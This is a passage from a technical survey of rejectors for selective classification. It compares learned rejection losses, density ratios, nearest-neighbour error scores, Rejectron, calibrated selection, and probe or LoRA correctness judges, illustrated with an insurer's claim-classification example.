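Even simple rejectors are unstable when trained on small samples. In *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, Nguyen (2026) fitted logistic regressions on question embeddings to predict whether three older open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, would answer multiple-choice questions correctly. Across the three models, the rejectors' AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.76 with 25 labels, from 0.57 to 0.68 with 250, and from 0.62 to 0.65 with about 1,000.

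The average log-probability that each model assigned to the words of its own answer needed no labels and scored 0.65 to 0.71. These models answered only 31% to 44% of the questions correctly, so Nguyen's samples contained many errors, while the insurer's 350 summaries contain only about 70.

A rejector that accepts everything is right about 80% of the insurer's predictions, so the area under the risk-coverage curve on held-out summaries is a better guide than accuracy. Practitioners often give errors more weight in training. A weight of four would make the 70 errors count as much as the 280 correct predictions, but it adds no information about errors and distorts the probabilities. In a logistic regression, it multiplies the estimated odds of an error by about four. A summary with a 20% chance of error (odds of 1 to 4) would then get an estimate of about 50%, and Chow's rule with c = 0.3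 would wrongly reject it.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026) encountered this distortion in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. They trained rejectors with such weights on answers from Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024. A random forest, a logistic regression and XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, used embeddings of the passage, question and answer, and had expected calibration errors between 0.23 and 0.30. Alves and Vermeersch attribute these errors partly to the weights and partly to the difference in accepted answers between SQuAD's training and test questions. Fitting a logistic regression on each score alone, which preserves the order of the scores, reduced the error to 0.02 or less.

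### Features that identify the group instead of the error

A rejector can look useful because it recognises a group with many errors, even if it cannot find the errors within that group. Suppose the insurer tests a rejector on 500 letters with 30 errors and 500 summaries with 100 errors. The rejector gives every letter a score of 0.9 and every summary a score of 0.7. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives a formula that exposes the problem:

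pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups

Here λ is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong prediction in which both predictions come from the same group, which is 0.48 in the example. The AUROC is 0.50 within groups, because all the scores in a group are tied, and 0.80 between groups. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.65, which suggests moderate skill, but the rejector's scores cannot be used to choose which summaries within a group to send to a clerk.

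*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) found this problem in failure predictors for coding agents. The study covered seven recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5, on 500 software issues. Simple text classifiers predicted whether an attempt would fail from its unfinished record, with a pooled AUROC of about 0.62. The share of other models that failed the same issue reached 0.92, even though it uses no information from the attempt. When this measure of difficulty and the model's identity were already used for prediction, adding the text classifiers' scores brought no measurable gain in any of 18 configurations.

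*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports a similar result. A predictor using only information about the task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.83, while one using the first two turns of an attempt reached only 0.52 when comparing attempts at the same task.

Recognising difficult inputs is still useful to the insurer, which classifies each summary only once and so cannot compare attempts. But recognising them by group works poorly when the groups are coarse or their error rates change. If the rejector has learned that short texts are usually summaries and that summaries are often misclassified, it will also reject short letters that the classifier handles well. The insurer can check for this by computing the AUROC separately for letters and summaries, and for each broker if there are enough labels. It should also compare the rejector with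 a score that uses only the group's error rate.

A linear projection of Zhang and colleagues' embeddings separated SQuAD from HotpotQA almost perfectly, but right and wrong answers overlapped much more. A rejector trained on both datasets can therefore learn which dataset a question comes from much more easily than whether the answer is right.

### Rejectors that do not transfer

Nguyen's rejectors learned to identify hard multiple-choice questions, but this did not transfer to trivia questions. Their average AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.55, while the log-probability's average AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.78.

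Alves and Vermeersch fitted their rejectors on a larger sample of about 75,000 questions, nearly all from SQuAD, but this did not solve the problem. On six other datasets, Gemma's accuracy fell from 81% to 65%, and the rejectors' AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.73. Coverage at 95% accuracy fell far more, from between 9% and 23% to below 0.5%, even with thresholds chosen on the new answers. Log-probability did no better, with coverage falling from 15.4% to 0.3%. A logistic regression on Gemma's internal values kept 20.7% coverage, down from 62.1%, but a vendor's interface usually does not give access to those values.

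Internal values did not transfer reliably either. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models from 2025, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, judge whether programs the models had written were correct. The researchers trained a logistic regression on the models' internal values from 512 right and 512 wrong verdicts to predict whether new verdicts were right.

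On new problems from the same benchmark, the rejector's AUROC was 0.70 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.83 for gpt-oss. On a second benchmark with more practical programming tasks, it was 0.48 for both, slightly worse than chance, while the verdict's probability had AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.60. Changing the programming language had a smaller effect: the rejector's AUROC fell from about 0.77 to 0.67 for both models but stayed above that of the verdict's probability. Labels from a related setting may therefore be useful only when the shift is mild.

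Even the relation between the classifier's own probabilities and correctness can change under distribution shift. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) measured how the log-probability of answers from Qwen3-8B-Base related to correctness on six benchmarks. The relation was strongly positive on mathematics problems and negative on a test of following instructions. A rejector that learned to trust likely answers on the mathematics problems would tend to accept wrong answers on the instruction-following test.

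*SHIFT-JEV* gives output features a more favourable test on the Qwen3 models. Its rejector is a logistic regression on MaxProb, the margin between the two most likely options, the spread of the probabilities and the number of options. Like Kamath and colleagues' rejector, it was trained on source data and outside datasets that were not in the test.

On the smaller model, the rejector ranked errors no better than MaxProb, with an area of 0.228 against 0.229, but its threshold transferred better. With a 10% limit on selective risk and the same procedure for choosing thresholds, average selective risk on nine shifted test sets was 6.4% for the rejector and 16.0% for MaxProb, at coverages of 38% and 43%. This is probably because a given MaxProb means something different with 4 options than with 77, and the rejector receives the number of options as input. Adding the input's distance from the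 source data made the ranking worse, because the model was often wrong on distant inputs in the training sets but not in all the test sets.

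## Learning a rejector by a rejection loss or a density ratio

The logistic regressions and random forests described so far learn to predict errors, and the insurer chooses a threshold afterwards. Other methods derive the rejector from a stated objective, such as the total cost of errors and rejections, while the base classifier stays fixed. Three of the objectives below have the same ideal solution, which is to reject inputs whose error probability e(x) is above a threshold, as Chow's rule does. In practice, they differ in how they estimate e(x) and in the data they require.

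### Training on the cost of errors and rejections

Mohri, Andor and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor*, train the rejector on the cost itself. Let m be +1 if the base classifier's prediction is right and −1 if it is wrong. The rejector outputs a number r(x) and accepts the prediction when this number is positive. The *rejection loss* is then:

- 0 if r(x) > 0 and m = +1
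- 1 if r(x) > 0 and m = −1
- c if r(x) ≤ 0

By Chow's rule, the best r(x) is positive exactly when e(x) is below c.

Gradient-based training cannot minimise this loss, because the loss depends only on the sign of r(x). A small change to the rejector's weights usually changes no signs, so the loss stays the same and gives no indication of which way to move. Finding the best signs by search is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Mohri and colleagues therefore minimise a smooth substitute, or *surrogate*, that is never smaller than the rejection loss:

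exp(α(r(x) − m)/2) + c × exp(−β r(x))

The first term penalises acceptance, much more heavily when the prediction is wrong. The second penalises rejection. The user can choose α freely, but β has to match it:

β = (α / 2c) × (c e^(α/2) + (1 − c) e^(−α/2))

With the insurer's c = 0.3 and α = 2, β is about 3.58. The value of r(x) that minimises the average surrogate is 0.13 for a summary with a 10% chance of error, exactly 0 at 30%, and −0.04 at 40%, so it changes sign where the chance of error equals c, as it should. With β = 1, the minimising r(x) would be negative even for a prediction that was certain to be right, and the rejector would reject everything.

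The paper's main theorem bounds how far a rejector can be from the best possible one. For these values of c and α it gives:

excess rejection loss ≤ 1.89 × √(excess surrogate loss)

Here "excess" means the average loss minus the smallest average that any function of the input could achieve. If training drives the excess surrogate loss to zero, the rejector makes the same decisions as Chow's rule. The bound guarantees a rejection loss within 0.01 of the best only if the excess surrogate loss is below 0.00003, and a rejector fitted to 350 labels will not get close to that. Both averages are over the distribution that supplied the labels, so the theorem covers brokers' summaries only if the labels come from summaries.

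The insurer can reach the same threshold more simply by training an ordinary logistic regression to predict errors, with weights on the examples. Accepting a wrong prediction adds 1 − c more loss than rejecting it, and rejecting a correct one adds c more than accepting it. The insurer therefore weights errors by 0.7 and correct predictions by 0.3, and rejects when the weighted probability of an error exceeds 50%. The weights multiply the odds of an error by 7/3, which turns a true probability of 30% into 50%. Alves and Vermeersch found that weighting distorts probabilities, but this does no harm when the weights match c and the threshold is 50%. On two datasets of small images, the loss proposed by Mohri and colleagues generally gave higher coverage than a weighted loss at the same accuracy.

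### The experiment with 2,000 labelled rewrites

Their main test was on decontextualization, rewriting a sentence from a passage so that it makes sense alone, such as by replacing "she" with a name. A sentence can have many acceptable rewrites, so comparing the output with a single reference would not show whether it was right. The researchers instead judged by hand 2,000 outputs of a finetuned mT5 XXL, a large language model from 2020. They marked 220 (11%) as wrong. Another 761 relied on information in the page's title or subtitle, and they counted these as right.

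The rejector was a second large model of the same family, already finetuned for decontextualization, which read the passage and the proposed rewrite. Each of four runs used 1,500 training examples, about 165 of them errors, and 500 test examples. Mohri and colleagues trained a separate rejector for each value of c. They compared these rejectors with MaxProb and with the same model trained on cross-entropy loss. The table shows results for each method at selective risks of about 5% and 3%.

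| Method | Selective risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection loss, c = 0.05 | 5.1% | 88.1% |
| Cross-entropy | 5.1% | 64.4% |
| MaxProb | 5.8% | 40.5% |
| Best possible | 5.0% | 93.6% |
| Rejection loss, c = 0.03 | 3.1% | 62.1% |
| Cross-entropy | 3.5% | 50.9% |
| MaxProb | 2.8% | 22.5% |
| Best possible | 3.0% | 91.7% |

The rejection loss came close to the limit at a risk of 5%. The comparison at 3% is less clear because the cross-entropy rejector's coverage had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across the four runs.

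One claimed advantage is that the rejector needs no separate threshold, because its cut-off is fixed at zero. The results only partly support this. An ideal rejector with c = 0.05 accepts only predictions whose error probability is below 5%, so its selective risk must also be below 5%, and is usually well below. The trained rejectors had selective risks of 5.1% at c = 0.05, 4.7% at c = 0.04 and 3.1% at c = 0.03, so they accepted too many predictions. The insurer would still have to check the cut-off on held-out summaries.

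The experiment also involved no distribution shift. The passages were a random sample from English Wikipedia, and the base model's training data for this task came from the same source. The rejector had billions of parameters and could already do the task. The insurer could use the same loss with the short feature lists described earlier, but these results do not show how much it would gain.

### Dividing an ideal distribution by the real one

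Soen, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios*, derive the rejector from a comparison of two distributions. Let P be the distribution of inputs that the base classifier meets. Let Q be an imagined distribution over the same inputs, reweighted so that the classifier does well on it. If Q only had to minimise the average loss, it would consist entirely of the safest input, so the objective adds a penalty for moving away from P:

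average loss under Q + λ × distance between P and Q

The classifier would perform better if inputs with a density ratio ρ(x) = Q(x)/P(x) below 1 were less common. The rejector declines to predict on x when ρ(x) is at or below a threshold τ.

The simplest case uses half the average of (ρ(x) − 1)² under P as the distance, and a loss of 1 for each error. The problem is then to minimise the average of ρ(x)e(x) + (λ/2)(ρ(x) − 1)², subject to ρ(x) averaging 1, since Q must be a distribution. Setting the derivative equal to a constant b, which enforces this condition, gives e(x) + λ(ρ(x) − 1) = b. Averaging both sides over P shows that b is the overall error rate ē, so:

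ρ(x) = 1 + (ē − e(x)) / λ

The formula holds when λ is large enough to keep every ratio positive. Suppose that λ = 1 and that the insurer's summaries come in three kinds, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and error rates of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50. The overall error rate is then 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.185.

| Kind of summary | Share in P | Error probability | Ratio ρ | Share in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
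| Plain | 50% | 0.05 | 1.135 | 56.8% |
| Abbreviated | 30% | 0.20 | 0.985 | 29.6% |
| Garbled | 20% | 0.50 | 0.685 | 13.7% |

With τ = 0.885, the rejector follows Chow's rule with c = 0.3, rejecting inputs whose error probability is at least 0.3. Here it rejects only the garbled summaries.

Other distances change the ratios but not their order. With the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, ρ(x) is proportional to exp(−e(x)/λ), and the three ratios become 1.13, 0.97 and 0.72. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) extends the method by reweighting pairs of inputs and labels, then averaging over the labels to get a ratio for each input. With the KL divergence and a loss of 1 per error, this ratio also decreases as e(x) increases, so thresholding it rejects the same inputs as the original method at any given coverage.

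Estimating e(x) is therefore still the hard part, and the density ratio does not help with it. Soen and colleagues estimate e(x) from the base classifier's probabilities after temperature scaling. They use −log p as the loss, which temperature scaling also minimises. The expected loss is then the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the classes, so the rejector ranks inputs by entropy. This gives the same order as MaxProb when there are two classes, but the order can differ when there are four. For example, probabilities of 0.50, 0.50, 0 and 0 have an entropy of 0.69, while 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 have an entropy of 1.18. The rejector would accept the first prediction before the second, although the second is more likely to be right if the probabilities are calibrated.

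The method needs few labels because it uses them only to fit the temperature and choose τ. Soen and colleagues tested it on six datasets of sensor readings and images, choosing τ to accept about 80% of inputs. They compared their rejector with a two-stage method that uses a surrogate loss to train a rejector for a fixed classifier, and with three methods that train the classifier and rejector together. The table gives accuracy on accepted inputs, with coverage in brackets, for the Kullback–Leibler version and the best of the three joint methods on each dataset.

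| Dataset | No rejection | Density ratio | Two-stage surrogate | Best joint method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 90.2% | 97.2% (80%) | 91.4% (74%) | 95.5% (81%) |
| Retinal scans | 91.9% | 97.1% (81%) | 93.4% (86%) | 95.4% (81%) |
| Gas sensors | 94.1% | 99.2% (80%) | 98.1% (80%) | 98.7% (80%) |
| Gas sensors, 25% of training labels flipped | 93.8% | 97.3% (80%) | 95.9% (82%) | 99.0% (77%) |

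The two-stage surrogate method, which resembles that of Mohri and colleagues, did poorly on CIFAR-10, so their gains on decontextualization may not carry over to every task. Labels were flipped only in the training data, and no test involved a shift in the inputs. The main comparison also omits a plain MaxProb threshold, the baseline most similar to the density ratio, so it doesn't show that the density ratio improves on that baseline. The insurer's classifier reports probabilities 11 points too high on the summaries, and any error that remains after temperature scaling passes directly into the ratio.

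### Comparing an input with past right and wrong predictions

In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) avoid using the classifier's probabilities by estimating a different ratio, p_right(x)/p_wrong(x), where p_right is the distribution of inputs that the base classifier gets right and p_wrong is the distribution of those it gets wrong. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which is about deciding which of two distributions an observation came from, implies that accepting the inputs with the highest ratio lets through the fewest wrong predictions among all rules that reject the same share of right ones.

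Bayes' rule connects this ratio to the error probability. If the classifier's overall accuracy is a, then:

p_right(x) / p_wrong(x) = (1 − e(x))/e(x) × (1 − a)/a

The last factor is the same for every input, so the ratio falls as e(x) rises and again ranks inputs in the same order as Chow's rule. At 80% accuracy, rejecting when e(x) is above 0.3 is the same as rejecting when the ratio is below 0.58.

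To estimate the ratio, Heng and Soh run the classifier on labelled examples and store their embeddings in two sets, one for correctly classified examples and one for misclassified ones. For a new input, their Δ-KNN score is the average log distance to its k nearest neighbours in the misclassified set, minus the same average for the correctly classified set. They used k = 25. A second score, Δ-MDS, fits bell-shaped distributions to the two sets and compares the input's distances to them. Either score can be added to the logit margin (the largest logit minus the second largest), which Liang and colleagues had proposed as a confidence score.

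The main tests used ImageNet and several shifted versions of it. The method drew its right and wrong sets from ImageNet's labelled training photographs, so it used no labels from the shifted data. Each shifted test set also contained ordinary ImageNet images. The classifiers were CLIP (which matches images to text descriptions), EVA (a large image classifier) and ResNet-50 (a much older network). The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, averaged over ordinary ImageNet and three shifted versions: newly collected photographs, sketches and strongly corrupted images.

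| Confidence score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 0.115 | 0.054 | 0.165 |
| Distance to all training images | 0.131 | 0.056 | 0.364 |
| Δ-KNN | 0.073 | 0.043 | 0.253 |
| Logit margin | 0.074 | 0.041 | 0.162 |
| Δ-KNN plus margin | 0.064 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Δ-MDS plus margin | 0.065 | 0.039 | 0.158 |

Separating correctly classified neighbours from misclassified ones made distance far more useful, which fits the earlier distinction between unfamiliar inputs and likely errors. But the logit margin, which needs no labels, accounted for about four-fifths of the improvement over MaxProb for CLIP. The MaxProb baseline was also unscaled, and temperature scaling greatly improved the ranking for at least one ImageNet classifier in Cattelan and Silva's tests. For ResNet-50, the distance scores alone were much worse than MaxProb.

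The gains were smaller on text. Heng and Soh finetuned DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, on Amazon reviews and tested it on reviews from a shifted distribution. MaxProb had an area of 0.139, and Δ-KNN alone had 0.142. The best combination, Δ-MDS plus MaxProb, had 0.136.

They also varied the number of labelled images in the right and wrong sets, using CLIP on ordinary ImageNet. Δ-KNN plus the margin had an area of 0.0398 with all of the roughly 1.3 million training images, 0.0458 with 1% of them, and 0.0481 with 0.1%, about one image per class. The margin alone had 0.0483, so using around 1,300 labels barely improved on it.

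The insurer has only four classes, which makes the task easier, but about 70 of its 350 training summaries are misclassified. Averaging over the 25 nearest of these would use more than a third of the wrong set. The insurer could follow Heng and Soh more closely and build the sets from policyholders' letters, of which it has many more. That works only if summaries close to misclassified letters in the embedding tend to be misclassified too.

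### Rejecting where equally good classifiers disagree

Rejectron, an algorithm by Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, needs labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, but no target labels. It handles two classes and works as follows:

1. Choose a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and train a member h on the labelled source data.
2. Search the family for another classifier that agrees with h on the source examples but disagrees with it on as many accepted target inputs as possible.
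3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat the search on what remains, and stop when no classifier disagrees with h on more than a chosen share ε of the target inputs.

Suppose that a number's correct label is "yes" if it lies inside some unknown interval and "no" otherwise. The source data contain "yes" examples from 3 to 7 and "no" examples at 1 and 9, so the interval's lower end could be anywhere between 1 and 3, and its upper end anywhere between 7 and 9. If many target inputs fall into these gaps, some interval fits the source data as well as h does but classifies them differently from h, so Rejectron rejects them. It accepts a target input at 5 because every interval that fits the source data contains 5. It also accepts one at 20,000, although 20,000 is unlike anything in the source data, because no interval that fits contains it.

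The guarantee assumes that the family contains the true labelling rule and that this rule holds for both source and target. The true rule agrees with h on the source data, since h makes no errors there. If h were wrong on accepted inputs that made up more than a share ε of the target inputs, the true rule would be a classifier in the family that disagrees with h on all of these inputs, and the search could not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a source example it has seen, so it will seldom reject new source examples.

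With n labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

- share of target inputs accepted and misclassified ≤ 2ε*
- share of source inputs rejected ≤ ε*

where ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

Here d is the *VC dimension* of the family, the largest number of points that classifiers in the family can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on four features, d = 5. With δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, ε* is 0.20 and the theorem's upper limit on errors is 41% of the target inputs. With n = 1,000,000, ε* falls to 0.024 and the limit to 4.8%. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that for some families no algorithm can improve on the √(d/n) rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

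By the theorem, the share of the target distribution that the algorithm rejects is at most the source rejection rate plus the total variation distance between source and target. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Abbreviations make brokers' summaries easy to tell from letters, so the distance is probably close to 1 and the limit too loose to be useful to the insurer.

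The assumptions are also hard to meet with neural networks. A large network can usually fit all the source examples and still give the opposite answer on almost any target input, in which case Rejectron rejects nearly everything. A simpler family of classifiers may not contain the true rule. If the best classifier in the family has an error rate of η on both distributions, the combined rate of errors and rejections can't be guaranteed to fall below the order of √η, which is something like 10% when η is 1%.

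Goldwasser and colleagues ran small proof-of-concept experiments on handwritten letters. They used a variant of their method that compares pairs of classifiers and ignores the training labels, so it works with a classifier that has any number of classes. In one test, they trained the classifier on lower-case letters and mixed capitals into the target inputs. The variant rejected mostly capitals, and accuracy on the accepted letters was high.

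### Selecting for calibrated probabilities

A user who acts on the probabilities may need a different objective. Suppose the insurer reserves money for each claim in proportion to its class probabilities, and the summaries fall into two groups. In the first group, the classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time. In the second, it gives a probability of 95% but is right only 80% of the time. Chow's rule with c = 0.25 rejects the first group, whose error probability is 30%, and accepts the second, whose error probability is 20%. A rejector that selects for calibrated probabilities would instead accept the first group and reject the second, where the classifier is overconfident.

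Calibrated selective classification, a method from Fisch and colleagues, trains a selector network to reduce calibration error among accepted predictions while keeping coverage at a chosen level. Ordinary calibration error is awkward to optimise with gradients because it depends on sorting predictions into groups, so they use a smooth substitute that compares predictions with similar probabilities. To prepare for shift without target labels, they perturb labelled source data, for example by distorting images, and train the selector on the results. The selector learns to recognise inputs whose probabilities become unreliable under these perturbations. In tests on image classification and lung cancer risk, the method lowered calibration error on accepted inputs, including under shifts that differed from the simulated ones. An insurer could simulate brokers' summaries by abbreviating words in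 policyholders' letters, but the benefit would depend on how closely the results matched real summaries.

Selective recalibration (Zollo et al., *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, 2024) trains a selector together with a correction such as temperature scaling. Suppose the classifier reports 90% confidence on summaries from two brokers but is right on 90% of one broker's and 60% of the other's. A correction based only on the reported probability has to adjust both in the same way. If the selector rejects the second broker's summaries, the correction can fit the first broker's. The user chooses the share of inputs to reject. In tests on medical images and on image classifiers like CLIP, training the selector and the correction together gave lower calibration error than choosing them separately.

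Neither objective rewards accuracy directly, because calibrated predictions can still often be wrong. The insurer mainly wants fewer misfiled claims, so it would have to add a limit on the error probability.

### What each method assumes

| Method | Data it needs | Main assumption | When the assumption breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection loss | Predictions marked right or wrong, ideally from the target | The marked sample represents the target and contains enough errors | The labels come from another setting, or the base classifier makes few errors |
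| Density ratio | Class probabilities, and a small labelled sample for the temperature and threshold | The probabilities are calibrated on the target | Overconfidence varies between inputs, so one temperature cannot correct it |
| Likelihood ratio (Δ-KNN, Δ-MDS) | Embeddings of many labelled examples, which can come from the source | Inputs close to past errors are likely to be errors | The wrong set is small, or the embedding does not separate right from wrong |
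| Rejectron | Many labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs | A simple family contains a rule that is correct on both source and target | The labelling rule changes, no simple rule is exact, or source and target barely overlap |
| Calibrated selective classification | Labelled source data and a way to perturb it | The simulated perturbations resemble the real shift | The target differs in a way that nobody simulated |
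| Selective recalibration | A labelled calibration set and embeddings | One simple correction fits the accepted inputs | The sample is too small to fit both the selector and the correction, or the target shifts again |

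## Checking answers with language models and entailment classifiers

The rejectors described so far mostly score a prediction from a short list of numbers. A language model can instead read the input and the proposed answer and estimate whether the answer is right. This doesn't require labels. The insurer can prompt the model to judge whether the answer is correct and use the probability of "yes" as the confidence score. To improve on that score, the insurer can mark predictions right or wrong as before and train the model to predict the mark from each summary and its prediction.

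There are two common ways to do the training. One is to leave the language model frozen and train a *probe*, a small classifier whose features are the model's internal activations (the numbers each layer computes for each word). The logistic regressions that Campos and colleagues fitted to internal values were probes.

*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, changes the model itself, but only slightly. Hu and colleagues proposed it in 2021. Let W be one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and uses this matrix in its place:

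W + (α/r) × BA

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed scaling number. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged. The *rank* r is small, and across all inputs the added term can change the matrix's output along at most r directions. With r = 8, the update to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 65,536 weights, 0.4% of the matrix's 16.8 million. Updating two such matrices in each of 32 layers means training 4.2 million numbers. That is still a lot for 350 labels, and the method relies on the pretrained model needing only a small adjustment.

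If the insurer's base classifier is a language model, the insurer can classify with the original weights and switch on the update only for grading, so the classifier's predictions stay the same.

### Why a probe was not enough

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compared probes with LoRA on LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and an instruction-tuned version of each. These 2023 models are far weaker than current ones, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the scores.

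They trained on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets and tested on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. One version of the test was multiple choice. In the other, the model had to write its own answer, and a stronger language model graded it. The researchers trained three kinds of rejector:

- a small neural network on the frozen model's last-layer activations (the probe)
- the same network with a LoRA update of rank 8 to the model beneath it
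- a LoRA update with a prompt that poses correctness as a multiple-choice question, so that the model predicts "yes" or "no" as ordinary text

On multiple-choice questions, the probe alone beat the untrained scores. On written answers, good results required both LoRA and the prompt. Untrained scores are weak on written answers because a model spreads its probability over many phrasings of the same answer, so any one phrasing of a correct answer can have a low probability. Ranking answers by the confidence percentage the model gave when asked worked about as well as using the weaker trained rejectors, but the percentages were badly calibrated.

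Another experiment helps explain the probe's weakness. Kapoor and colleagues kept the right and wrong marks in the training data but replaced every answer with an incorrect one, so a rejector could learn only which questions the model tends to get wrong. This rejector did about as well as the probe and much worse than LoRA trained on the real answers. General-purpose sentence embeddings also matched the probe. The probe may therefore have learned mostly which questions are hard, while LoRA also learned to compare the answer with the question.

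When training with LoRA, the researchers added a penalty for moving the model's predictions away from those of the original model. The penalty reduced the average expected calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8%. The AUROC hardly changed, at 70.2% without the penalty and 71.6% with it.

The LoRA rejectors transferred well. They did about as well on social science as on other subjects, although the training data contained almost none of it. A rejector trained on multiple-choice questions ranked written answers better than a probe trained on written answers. Rejectors also worked on other models' answers, and those built on Mistral 7B ranked LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than those built on LLaMA-2 7B itself. The insurer could therefore train an open-weight model to grade a classifier it can reach only through a vendor's interface. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the untrained scores.

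### Trained judgments on an unfamiliar dataset

Transfer was much worse in tests from August 2026. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. They used four question-answering datasets, with 2,000 labelled examples from each, half of them unanswerable. Unlike Kapoor and colleagues, they trained on one dataset at a time.

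They compared LoRA with a small network that adds a vector to the activations at three middle layers. They call this network a probe too, but it changes the activations as well as reading them, so "editing probe" is a clearer name. The simplest method was a fixed direction:

d = average activations when the passage is sufficient − average activations when it is not

The score for a new input is the dot product of d and the input's activations, so the method requires computing two averages and no training. The table gives the accuracy of the judgments for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024. The last column is the average over all pairs of different datasets.

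| Method | Same dataset | Another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no training | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Editing probe | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| LoRA | 91.2% | 68.9% |
| Fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |

On a new dataset, both trained methods did worse than asking the model. The comparison somewhat favors the fixed direction, though, because Luo and colleagues reset its threshold to the median score on each new dataset, while the trained methods kept their original thresholds. The median is a good choice when exactly half of the questions are unanswerable.

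Another experiment shows how much the cut-off matters. Luo and colleagues trained the editing probe to choose among two answers and "cannot answer". They made a quarter of the items unanswerable by replacing the relevant text. They trained one probe on αNLI, where the task is to choose the better explanation for two observations, and another on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning.

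At 1.5 billion parameters, neither probe transferred. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a text continues, the αNLI probe abstained on only 8% of the unanswerable items, while the MuSiQue probe abstained on 70% of the answerable ones.

At 7 billion parameters, the αNLI probe abstained on 85% of HellaSwag's unanswerable items and handled 72.6% of all items correctly. The MuSiQue probe handled 68.2% correctly, less than the 70.2% from an untrained model with a "cannot answer" option in its prompt. When Luo and colleagues reset the thresholds so that each method abstained on a quarter of the items, the MuSiQue probe rose to 74.4% and the prompted model to 78.4%. A misplaced threshold therefore caused much of the probe's loss in accuracy, but the probe did not beat the prompted model even with a better one. The insurer does not know what share of its predictions to reject, so it would need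 labelled summaries to reset the threshold.

The performance of an ordinary probe, which only reads activations, also depended on model size. Trained on αNLI, the probe separated answerable from unanswerable HellaSwag items with an AUROC of 0.63 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.83 at 3 billion and 0.96 at 7 billion. These figures may overstate how well it recognizes unanswerable items, since replaced text leaves traces that are easy to detect.

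Varied training data helped. A 7-billion-parameter editing probe trained on 2,000 items, half from αNLI and half from MuSiQue, abstained on 10% of HellaSwag's answerable items, while the probe trained on 2,000 MuSiQue items abstained on 27%. This may partly explain why Kapoor and colleagues, who used 16 training datasets, saw better transfer. The insurer should therefore label summaries from several brokers, even if one of them sends most of the claims.

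The insurer could compute a fixed direction from its own data by taking the average activations for right predictions and subtracting the average for wrong ones. But Luo and colleagues tested whether a passage was sufficient, not whether an answer was correct. The correctness probes of Campos and colleagues did no better than chance on a second programming benchmark.

### Training on invented unanswerable questions

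A rejector can also learn from artificial failures. In *Semantic Flip* (2026), researchers built a rejector for a robot that answers questions from recorded video. They had only answerable questions to train on, so they made unanswerable ones in two ways. A language model rewrote questions to be ambiguous, subjective or based on a false premise. Image-editing software erased the object each question was about from every frame of the video. The rejector was a three-layer probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a frozen model that takes both images and text.

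The first test had 190 answerable and 190 unanswerable questions. The probe rejected 82% of the unanswerable questions, but also 48% of the answerable ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions rejected with the share of rejections that were correct, was 0.711. The best prompt for a 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.675. Both scores are close to the 0.667 that rejecting every question would score. The probe's advantage is clearer in the average of the accuracies on answerable and unanswerable questions, which was 66.8% for the probe and 56.8% for the prompt.

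The probe also recognised kinds of unanswerable question that it had not seen in training. It rejected 89% of questions about information missing from the video and 68% of requests beyond the robot's abilities, compared with 69% of ambiguous questions, which were in its training.

The results were much better on a second test, about finding places on a campus. The probe rejected 95% of the unanswerable questions and only 3% of the answerable ones, for an F1 score of 0.956, compared with 0.887 for the best prompt. Training on the rewritten questions alone accounted for almost all of this performance, with a score of 0.949, while training on the edited videos alone gave 0.687. But language models drafted the unanswerable questions for both training and testing, while the answerable ones came from an existing dataset, so some of the probe's success may come from recognising a style of writing.

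The insurer could use a similar method to prepare for new classes. A language model could rewrite summaries to describe sick pets or lost cargo, and a probe could learn to reject them. This would not help when the classifier labels a summary of a burst pipe "travel", because one of the existing classes is correct for that summary.

### Asking whether the text supports the answer

An entailment classifier takes two texts, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. To check an answer, a program turns the question and answer into a statement, then uses the source text as the premise and the statement as the hypothesis. If the classifier predicts that the statement does not follow from the source, the rejector rejects the answer.

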